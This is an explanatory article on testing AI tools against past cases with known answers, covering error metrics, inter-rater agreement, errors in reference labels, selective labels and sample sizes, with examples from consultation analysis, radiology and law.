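# Testing AI tools on past cases with known answers: law, medicine, audit and public comment review

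## What a test on past cases measures

In a backtest, an organisation runs a tool on past cases that people have already analysed and compares its output with a reference answer, which the test treats as correct. The reference answer is either what those people recorded or what later turned out to be true. The result is an error rate, the share of cases in which the tool's output was wrong. Law firms, hospitals, auditors and government departments all keep archives of finished cases, so they can run a backtest before using an AI tool on live work.

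The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes such a test in the British civil service. The department runs about 55 public consultations a year, and some of them draw hundreds of thousands of free-text responses. Researchers have traditionally read the responses, drawn up a list of themes, and recorded which themes each response mentions, which social scientists call coding. The department and the Alan Turing Institute built a tool to do this using large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Before using it on live consultations, the developers gave it the human list of themes and about 9,100 responses, to 11 questions, that people had already coded. On average the tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned to a response, and 71% of the themes that it assigned matched theirs. The human coders had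 not seen the tool's output, so it could not have influenced them. Only three of the questions came from a real government exercise, and paid online workers had answered the other eight to provide test material.

Bankers were already using the word "backtesting" by the mid-1990s. Each day, a bank's risk model estimated how much the bank might lose on its trading positions, and the bank then compared the estimate with its actual profit or loss for the day. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made this practice a rule for regulators. Losses should exceed the estimate on only one day in a hundred. A model was in the green zone if they did so on up to four of 250 trading days, in the yellow zone for five to nine, and in the red zone for ten or more, which meant the model almost certainly had a problem. The Committee now lists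 the document as superseded, but its account of the test's limits is still useful. A perfectly accurate model lands outside the green zone about 11% of the time by chance, according to the document's figures.

Investors use "backtest" in a slightly different sense. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a backtest as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy, in which the researcher applies a set of trading rules to old prices and works out what those rules would have earned.

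Weather forecasters also test their models on past cases. Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial*, explain how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its current model from starting dates across the past 20 years, partly to calibrate its forecasts and partly to assess their skill. Hagedorn, in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, adds that the centre produces these re-forecasts with the same model system as the real forecasts. This condition matters just as much for AI tools, because a backtest of last year's version of a tool gives no error rate for this year's. The Department for Transport had to rework its prompts and repeat its evaluation whenever it changed the underlying model.

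In banking and weather forecasting, the reference answer is an observed outcome, such as whether a loss occurred or rain fell. For a contract or a public comment, it is usually another person's reading of the same text, and experts often disagree about such readings.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agency has 1,000 old comments, and its staff recorded 100 of them as raising a certain legal objection. The agency runs a new tool over all 1,000. The tool flags 120 comments, including 85 of the staff's 100.

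| | Staff recorded the objection | Staff recorded no objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the comment | 85 (true positives) | 35 (false positives) | 120 |
| Tool did not flag it | 15 (false negatives) | 865 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this grid a confusion matrix. The prevalence, meaning the share of all cases that truly have the feature, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The usual measures of performance are ratios of the cells:

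- Recall is the share of true items that the tool finds: 85 / 100 = 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly what the tool took them for: 85 / 120 = 71%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.85 × 0.71 / (0.85 + 0.71) = 0.77.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right: (85 + 865) / 1,000 = 95%.

Recall and precision have the same numerator but different denominators, and they matter to different people. If the agency has a legal duty to answer every objection, the 15 missed comments are the main problem. The 35 false alarms mostly take up staff time, since somebody has to read and discard them.

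F1 uses a harmonic mean because it stays low when either precision or recall is low. A tool that flagged all 1,000 comments would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while the F1 score is 0.18. One limitation of F1 is that it gives missed objections and false alarms equal weight. Published F1 scores can also be averaged in different ways. For its blind test, the Department for Transport calculated F1 separately for each response and then took the mean, which gave 0.75. Combining a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71 directly would give 0.79.

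Accuracy is the most impressive of the four figures but the least informative. A tool that flagged nothing would score 90%, because it would be right about the 900 comments without the objection. The tool in the example scores 95% by making 50 errors instead of 100, which is a useful improvement but sounds less impressive than 95% accuracy. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) includes an example with the same 90% score and advises against using accuracy when one class of case is much more common than the other.

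When an event is rare, a forecaster can be right most of the time without being able to predict it. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 regional tornado forecasts in 1884 and put their accuracy between 95.6% and 98.6%, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. The full table is in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but he would have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

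Testing an LLM on old economic data carries the same risk. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, where "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. They therefore scored each kind of outcome (rise, cut, no change) separately and averaged the three results, a measure called balanced accuracy. A model that always answers "unchanged" gets one third on that measure.

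Precision also depends strongly on prevalence, which is easy to overlook when a test set has a higher share of positives than real life does. Suppose the same tool is used on a new batch of 10,000 comments, of which only 100 (1%) raise the objection. If it still finds 85% of those and still wrongly flags 35 in every 900 of the others, it produces 85 correct flags and 385 false alarms. Precision drops from 71% to 18%, although the tool is no worse than before. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm on one negative case in ten. Precision there falls from 0.889 when half of all cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. An organisation therefore needs to ask for the prevalence in the test before it can use a reported precision figure.

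### From past cases to future ones

The matrix describes 1,000 comments that nobody needs to read again. The agency wants to know about next year's comments, and to get there it has to rely on an argument:

1. The reference answers are right.
2. The tool has not had access to them.
3. Future cases resemble the past cases in the test.
4. Therefore the tool will be wrong about as often on future cases as it was in the test.

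If some of the recorded answers are wrong, the test counts some of the tool's correct answers as errors and some of its copies of human mistakes as successes. If the tool had access to the answers, its score may reflect memory or a leak, and it will do worse on cases whose answers it was not exposed to. If new cases differ from the past ones, the error rate may be accurate only for a kind of case that the tool will no longer receive.

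The argument also depends on the test having covered enough cases for chance errors to average out, and on the agency using the same version of the tool and the same instructions that it tested. Even then, the conclusion is only about how often the tool is right, and the tool may still be wrong about any particular comment.

If the second premise fails because the model had already been exposed to the outcomes, the tool's score is nearly always too high. Qian and colleagues say that a backtest of an LLM in finance is meaningful only if this premise holds. A failure of either of the other two premises can make the score too high or too low. For example, a tool can score too low because new cases are easier than the old ones, or because the people who did the work before it were careless. The score alone does not show which of these has happened. In one part of its evaluation, the Department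 for Transport had the tool draw up its own list of themes, and only half of them matched any on the human list, a precision of 0.5. The department could not tell how many of the rest the analysts had missed, how many they had thought too minor to list, and how many the tool had made up. These explanations have very different consequences for anyone deciding whether to use the tool.

### Benchmarks, parallel runs and spot checks

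A public benchmark is a fixed set of cases and answers that an outside group publishes for anyone to use. It lets a buyer compare dozens of tools on the same material without running any of them, but the cases are not the buyer's own. The Department for Transport found that small changes in the wording of its prompts altered the results, and it took this as a reason to test off-the-shelf tools thoroughly on the task at hand. An organisation can do this with a backtest on its own archive.

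In a parallel run, the tool processes live cases while people go on deciding them as before, and nobody acts on its output. This shows how the tool performs on current cases before anyone relies on it. Because the answers do not exist yet, they cannot have been in its training data. However, the organisation has to pay for both the tool and the full human analysis, and wait for cases to come in.

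A fair comparison also requires people to work without seeing the tool's output, because people who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, a tendency known as anchoring. When the Scottish Government first used Consult, another British tool for sorting consultation responses, on a live consultation, staff manually reviewed all 2,000 responses, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). They did this by amending the tool's own sorting, so the F1 score of 0.76 in the evaluation by French, Ryall and colleagues, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, measures how much they chose to change. The Department for Transport got an F1 of 0.75 when its human coders worked blind and 0.93 when reviewers corrected the tool's output. Anchoring probably explains some of that gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the two figures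 come from different questions and the department had upgraded its models for some of the later ones.

A spot check comes later still, once the tool is in use. People review a sample of its live output to estimate its current error rate. Unlike a test before launch, a spot check can reveal that the tool has got worse since launch, but by then its mistakes have begun to affect people.

The advantage of a backtest over a parallel run or a spot check is hindsight. It may take years to learn whether a set of accounts hid a fraud or whether a faint shadow on a scan was a tumour, but an auditor or a hospital that tests on old cases already has those outcomes when the test begins.

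Testing on past cases is also cheap. According to the Department for Transport, coding by hand typically takes up more than half of a consultation's budget and can last months, and a medium-sized consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000. In an archive of finished cases, that coding is already done and paid for, so the remaining cost is mostly running the tool and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. The test also harms no one, because the organisation has already decided these cases and a misread comment won't change the outcome. If the tool does badly, the organisation can change the instructions and run it again the same afternoon.

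That last convenience carries a risk, well known to investors, that the best result is due to luck. Bailey and colleagues calculated what happens when a researcher tries ten worthless versions of a trading strategy on one year of data and keeps the best. The winner's expected Sharpe ratio (average return above a risk-free asset, divided by its variability) is 1.57, though the true figure is zero. An agency does much the same thing if it tries ten prompts on the same 200 old comments and reports the highest score. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk in its own test, where it scored the tool on the same sets of responses it had used to develop it.

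An organisation with an archive of past cases may still need people to produce new reference answers, because past analysts coded for their own purposes and at their own level of detail. When the department tried its tool on several historical consultations, it found that the original analysts had used very broad themes, such as "Benefits (general)", where the tool picked out specific benefits. For eight of the eleven questions in its blind test, the department instead used reference answers that researchers had produced for the purpose, with three trained annotators reading every response.

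## Establishing the correct answers for past cases

An organisation running a backtest often finds more than one candidate for the right answer to a case. Somebody wrote a conclusion in the file, a colleague may have given a second opinion, and occasionally a later event settled the matter. AI developers call whichever answer they choose the "ground truth". Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that the preferred term in current guidance on medical AI is "reference standard" when the answers may be uncertain.

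### Four kinds of reference answer

The strongest evidence of the correct answer is a later outcome, such as a biopsy result or a company's restatement (a formal correction of its published accounts). An outcome is easy to get if it is already on file, but most cases never have one. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out that most patients never have a biopsy, and that getting one for every patient in a dataset would take an enormous investment.

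Outcomes can also involve more opinion than they seem to. A biopsy result, for example, depends on a pathologist's interpretation. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight experienced pathologists to independently examine slides of 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The panel's diagnosis differed from the one in the hospital's records in 14.9% of cases.

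A panel like this is the best way to establish the correct answer when the outcome isn't known. It is expensive because each case takes several people's time, and the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. The most experienced pathologist alone decided the 72 lesions without a majority, and the dataset doesn't distinguish those labels from the unanimous ones.

Using one expert is cheaper than using several, and lawyers often use only one when they test document review tools. But nobody can tell from one expert's answers how often another would have disagreed.

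The weakest kind of answer is whatever the file records. It is nearly free to collect, but a blank may mean either "no" or "nobody looked". Olayinka's data, in which pathologists marked cell nuclei on images of breast tissue, has one code for a nucleus that a pathologist failed to detect and another for an area that the pathologist never annotated. Few office archives record this distinction. Files can also make a decision look better than it was. Lebovitz and colleagues observe that if a patient never comes back, the clinic may conclude that the diagnosis was right, even if the patient got worse and went elsewhere.

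The choice of reference answers determines what a tool's accuracy means. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in a large US hospital watching managers evaluate five AI tools for radiology. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out. One of them estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand, and its developers reported an AUC of 0.989. (AUC, or AUROC, measures how well a tool ranks positive cases above negative ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) Their reference answer was the average reading of three paediatric radiologists. The hospital used the average of two of its own, and the tool's answers often differed from it. Radiologists use several atlases to judge bone age, and no outside test can show who is right. The 0.989 therefore measured how closely the tool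 reproduced the readings of the developers' three radiologists.

A tool for detecting breast cancer made headlines by outperforming every expert in a test. Its developers took their reference answers from radiologists who looked at a single mammogram, the same input the tool received. In practice, radiologists compare earlier images, consider the patient's history and order more tests if they are unsure. The managers considered it dangerous to diagnose from one mammogram, so they gave the test result little weight.

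### Measuring agreement with kappa

If the reference answers come from people, the organisation needs to know how far those people agree with each other. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two of them give the same answer. The trouble is that two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree often, whether or not they are reading carefully. Kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula:

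κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 public comments and mark those that raise a legal objection. Both mark the same 45, each marks five that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 45. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each reviewer marks half the comments, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

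Now suppose objections are rare. Both reviewers say yes to only five comments and no to 85, and they split on ten as before. Agreement is still 0.90. But each reviewer now says yes 10% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

Statisticians disagree about whether this drop is a flaw. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox. In their study, three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. The raters agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04. An alternative measure, AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently, was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues suggest always using it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) explains the usual complaint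 that kappa counts much of the agreement on the common answer as luck, even though both raters may have chosen that answer because they correctly recognised it.

However, a low kappa can also reflect real disagreement. In the clinical trials example, one rater found no community trials while the others found four and six, so they clearly disagreed about the rare category. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern among three language models used as raters. On one question they nearly always answered "false", so their agreement was high, but they disagreed about which few answers were true. Switching to AC1 would raise the number without fixing this, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 rests on a different model of chance and is not a direct substitute for kappa.

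Publishing the full grid of answers along with kappa is safer than publishing kappa alone. In the second example above, each reviewer marked ten comments as objections, but they agreed on only five, so if one reviewer's answers served as the reference, the other would have a recall of 50%. An agency that cares about objections should worry about that, even with 90% agreement overall. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", but James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

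For more than two raters, a version called Fleiss' kappa works in much the same way. Haggenmüller and colleagues got 0.70 overall, but only 0.43 for early melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. All eight pathologists agreed on ten of those 73 lesions. A tool's error rate on such lesions would depend heavily on which pathologists' answers the test treated as correct.

### How errors in the record distort the result

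Suppose that a tool is wrong in a share t of cases and that the record is wrong in a share h. On a yes/no task, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent:

observed disagreement = t(1 − h) + h(1 − t)

If the tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the record in 5%, the measured error rate is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.086, or 8.6%. That is more than double the tool's true rate, and most of the apparent mistakes are errors in the record. Even a perfect tool would have a measured error rate of 5%.

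Anyone who knows h can calculate t from the observed disagreement d, using t = (d − h) / (1 − 2h), which here gives 0.036 / 0.90 = 4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for people checking a model's answers. If they mark as correct a share s of the right answers, a share α of the wrong ones and a share r of all answers, the model's true accuracy is (r − α) / (s − α).

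The correction is very sensitive to h. If the record's error rate were 3% instead of 5%, the same 8.6% would imply a tool error of 6.0%. If it were 7%, the tool error would be only 1.9%. At 10% the formula gives a negative number, which suggests that the guess is too high or that the errors are not independent. It therefore makes sense to report a range. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of a tool that looks for strokes on head scans, does this by recalculating the tool's accuracy for a grid of assumed error rates in the radiologists' readings. It then repeats the calculation with 50,000 random draws and discards any that produce impossible counts.

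Errors in the record do even more damage when positives are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments truly raise an objection, and that the record is wrong about 5% of the comments with an objection and 5% of those without. It then lists 95 real objections and 45 false ones. A perfect tool flags the 100 real ones, matches 95 of the 140 on record, and gets a measured recall of 68%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) likewise found that unreliable expert readings make a test's measured sensitivity and specificity too low, by an amount that depends on prevalence and kappa. (Specificity is the share of true negatives that a test correctly leaves unflagged.)

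All of this assumes that the tool's errors are independent of the record's. If they share errors, the test can instead overstate the tool's accuracy, because it counts each shared error as a correct answer. The table compares independent and shared errors across 10,000 cases, with the tool wrong in 400 and the record wrong in 500 in both scenarios.

| | Independent errors | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
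| Both right | 9,120 | 9,400 |
| Only the tool wrong | 380 | 100 |
| Only the record wrong | 480 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 300 |
| Errors the test counts | 860 (8.6%) | 300 (3%) |
| The tool's true errors | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

In the right-hand column the tool looks better than it is. This happens whenever the tool repeats more than half of the record's mistakes.

A tool may share the record's mistakes because its developers trained it on similar records, or because the same phrase misleads both people and software. An AI system may also have produced the record. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines grading a tool against diagnoses that a language model extracted from radiology reports, and warns that any extraction errors carry over into the grade.

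Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two different references. Fifty-one high-school students sorted 50 knee X-rays by whether they showed arthritis, with and without help from an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help when scored against labels from the public repository that had also supplied the model's training labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the model's output, and this panel judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Mistakes shared by the model and the repository labels would explain part of the difference between the two results, but the study does not prove this. The second comparison used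 fewer images, and agreement among the panel members on the yes/no question was low (kappa 0.38). Baltay and colleagues describe their panel as a competing reference and do not claim it is better.

### Cases that nobody investigated

Outcomes are also limited because they exist only for cases that somebody chose to investigate. Doctors biopsy the lumps that worry them, and auditors may never learn of a fraud they did not suspect. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In medicine, where statisticians have studied it since at least the early 1980s, it is also called verification bias. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, financial auditing, hiring and content moderation.

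*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes how a model trained on such outcomes estimates the likelihood of a problem among cases where a person already expected one, rather than among all cases. A backtest on the same cases measures the model's accuracy only for that narrower group.

A model can perform much worse on cases without a recorded answer than on cases with one. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a stent or bypass. Only patients whose doctors had sent them for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, had a recorded answer. Among those patients, the models scored an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. For untested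 patients, the researchers compared the predictions with major cardiac events in the following 30 days, and the models scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually goes for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Disease is therefore more common among tested patients with a normal-looking ECG than among all patients with one. The models learned the link between normal-looking ECGs and disease from tested patients, and it doesn't hold for everyone else. A cardiac event is only a rough stand-in for the missing diagnosis, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models trained on types of heart attack that do show up on an ECG still scored 0.68 to 0.71.

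The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases that nobody investigated at the time. Suppose a company has 10,000 old contracts. Its lawyers fully read only the 1,000 that a manager had queried, and found an unlawful clause in 100 of them. An AI tool flags 90 of those 100, so its recall appears to be 90%. The lawyers then read 450 of the other 9,000, chosen at random, and find nine more contracts with unlawful clauses, of which the tool flagged three. Each sampled contract represents 20, so about 180 of the 9,000 contain such clauses, and the tool would have flagged about 60 of them. Estimated recall is now (90 + 60) / (100 + 180), or 54%. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine contracts, but it is a much better guide than 90% to the tool's recall across all 10,000. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) gives the general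 rule that the researcher controls each case's chance of selection and weights the case by the inverse of that chance.

A hospital can't biopsy healthy people at random, so it may need to use a weaker reference for the untested group. The developers of a breast ultrasound tool in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues used biopsy results where they existed and a physician's diagnosis a year later for everyone else. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment decisions made their natural recovery impossible to observe. It scores its tool separately against real outcomes where these are certain and against experts' estimates where they are not. Separate scores are sensible because a combined score would hide how much it depends on those estimates.

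### Repairing the reference answers

If the record itself is doubtful, two people usually analyse each case independently, a method called double coding. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples in random order without seeing the original label or the model's prediction, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. In about 69% of the changes, one expert accepted a contradiction they had at first overlooked.

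Double coding also gives an estimate of h. If two readers each err independently at rate h, they disagree on a fraction 2h(1 − h) of yes/no cases, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5% each. The estimate is too low if the readers tend to make the same mistakes.

When two readers can't agree, a third person adjudicates. Adjudicators should work without seeing the earlier answers, which can anchor their judgment, as may have happened to the Department for Transport's reviewers. To settle disputed answers for *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recomputed most of them from the patient's details without seeing either competing label. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (2026), by contrast, a senior expert saw three colleagues' labels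 before deciding, and the final answer matched their majority in all 115 treated cases. The study therefore does not treat agreement with those final answers as independent validation.

Recording why readers disagreed is also useful. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) distinguishes readers who missed something, readers who entered the wrong label and readers who hold a different view. The first two kinds of mistake call for a corrected label, while a difference of opinion may mean that the case has no single answer.

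To save experts' time, a study can re-examine only the cases where the tool and the record differ. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RadOnc-GPT*, which tested an AI agent that reads cancer patients' records. The agent disagreed with the existing labels on 48 of 395 patients. Oncologists reviewed those 48 and found 30 errors in the labels, 13 errors by the agent and five unclear cases. After this review, the agent's measured accuracy on the largest of the three tasks rose from 84.5% to 95.2%.

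Many of those corrections were probably right, but the procedure can only raise a tool's score, because each changed label turns an apparent error into a success. Mistakes that the tool and the record share go undetected because they count as agreements. If experts resolved all 300 disagreements in the right-hand column of the table above correctly, they would still count 100 as tool errors. The record would be more accurate, but the measured error rate would fall from 3% to 1%, further from the true rate of 4%. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) describe the same shortcut in medicine, where it is called discrepancy analysis, and say it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

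A random sample of the agreements can reveal the missing errors. In the example, reading 1,000 of the 9,700 agreements would turn up about 31 shared mistakes, which scales up to 300 and brings the total back to 400. *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (Gitau, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sample, taken to check a model that classifies white blood cells. Blood specialists reviewed all 1,789 disagreements between the model and the labels and judged the label wrong in 54.5% of them. They also reviewed 1,954 agreements and found that 8.0% had the wrong label and another 6.4% were ambiguous. The model had learned from most of these labels, so it is not surprising that it repeated some of their errors. The researchers drew the sample by cell type, so 8.0% is not the rate for the whole collection. But agreements outnumbered disagreements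 by about twenty to one in the training images, so even a rate of 3% would mean more wrong labels among the agreements than among the disagreements.

### When experts have no single answer to find

Some of these disagreements would remain however many experts read the case. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, neuroradiologists had several accepted ways to draw the border of a brain tumour, and each gave a different result. James argues more generally that disagreement between annotators can be legitimate, and that merging their answers into one label can erase it. On this view, an "error rate" for an interpretive task depends partly on whose interpretation the test adopted.

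One option is to drop the true answer and use agreement between people as the standard. Olayinka does this with five pathologists and 1,144 cell nuclei, estimating how likely a fixed AI system is to agree with the next qualified reader. The observed agreement was about 55%, but the estimate ranged from 42% to 65% depending on the assumptions made about the readers and the system. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration* (2024) similarly recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the reference is imperfect.

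An organisation can apply the same idea by having two of its staff code a set of cases independently. If the tool's answers match each person's about as often as the two people's answers match each other, using the tool is similar to adding another coder. As with accuracy, the organisation should check agreement on rare answers separately.

Agreement with experts has limits as a measure of a tool. If the experts agree on little, a tool can match them without being much use, and if they all miss the same thing, a tool that also misses it will score well. James points out that human agreement is not an upper limit on performance, because a tool can be more consistent than the people who supplied the answers. Agreement is a reasonable test if the organisation wants to know whether its own staff would have read a comment the same way. It is a poor substitute for checking the facts where they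 exist, such as whether a contract contains a renewal date or a patient has cancer.

Many archives contain both kinds of question, so the reference answers should include a category for cases that experts consider indeterminate. Baltay and colleagues analysed their results three times, first leaving out the indeterminate X-rays, then counting them all as healthy, then all as diseased. An organisation can calculate its tool's error rate in the same three ways. If the tool is acceptable by one calculation and unacceptable by another, more expert readings may not settle the matter, and the organisation has to decide how it wants such cases handled.

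## Choosing which past cases to test, and how many

An organisation can rarely produce good reference answers for its whole archive, so it tests the tool on a sample. The way it chooses the sample determines which future cases the tool's measured error rate applies to, and the size of the sample determines how precise that rate is.

### Defining the cases and drawing them

The organisation starts by writing down which cases the tool would handle in live use. A law firm might choose all supplier contracts signed since 2022, including amendments and scanned copies. Awkward cases belong in this set if the tool will receive them, because leaving them out makes the measured error rate too low.

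The definition also determines what a backtest is meant to estimate, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from accuracy on the particular questions in a test. The estimate for the wider population is less certain, because a different draw of cases would have given a different score. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

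The organisation then lists every eligible case and picks the test cases at random. If staff choose the cases, they may favour complete files and memorable disputes, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

A random sample can still contain too many or too few cases of one kind. Suppose that 10% of a firm's contracts are individually negotiated and the rest are standard forms. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 negotiated contracts on average, but could contain 12 or 28. To avoid this, the firm can divide the archive into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each one. A sample of 180 standard and 20 negotiated contracts would match the archive's proportions. Taking 100 of each would give a much better estimate of the error rate on negotiated contracts, but the firm would then have to weight the results by each group's share of the archive to get an overall error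 rate.

### How precise an error rate is

Suppose the tool makes six errors on 200 randomly drawn cases, an error rate of 3%. Another 200 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

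Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the tool's true error rate could be anywhere from about one in 70 cases to one in 16.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 0.6% to 5.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data with known answers. With 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior assumption about the rate and update it with the results.

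The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but the simple formula does much worse for a tool that is rarely wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, so it misses the true rate at least 37% of the time.

An F1 score needs an interval too. Because F1 isn't a simple proportion, Bowyer and colleagues simulate many plausible confusion matrices from the observed counts and calculate F1 for each. For the 1,000 comments in the earlier example, where F1 was 0.77, this gives a range from about 0.7 to a little over 0.8.

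A test with no errors at all doesn't prove that the tool is perfect. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so no errors in 300 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

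The same calculation gives the number of cases a test needs. The no-error figures below come from *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), and the one-error figures follow from the same binomial distribution. Each limit is one-sided, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a tool whose true rate is at the limit.

| To show that the error rate is below | Cases needed if the tool makes no errors | Cases needed if it makes one error |
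|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

These are minimums, and a good tool can fail such a short test. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. To give this tool about an 80% chance of showing that its error rate is below 1%, the organisation needs roughly 1,950 cases and can allow up to 12 errors.

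Choosing between two tools can also take a large sample. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), detecting a three-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 969 questions. Both models in the example answer the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

### Testing for something rare

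The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample that the tool should find, rather than the sample's total size. Suppose an archive holds 20,200 comments, and 200 of them raise a legal objection. A random sample of 500 would include about five objections. Even if the tool found all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall would start at 57%.

The agency can instead draw 100 of the 200 objections and 400 of the other 20,000 comments. Each sampled objection then stands for two objections in the archive, and each of the other sampled comments stands for 50. Suppose the tool finds 90 of the 100 objections and wrongly flags eight of the 400 other comments.

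| | In the sample | Weight | Estimate for the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections found | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Objections missed | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Comments wrongly flagged | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Comments correctly left alone | 392 | 50 | 19,600 |

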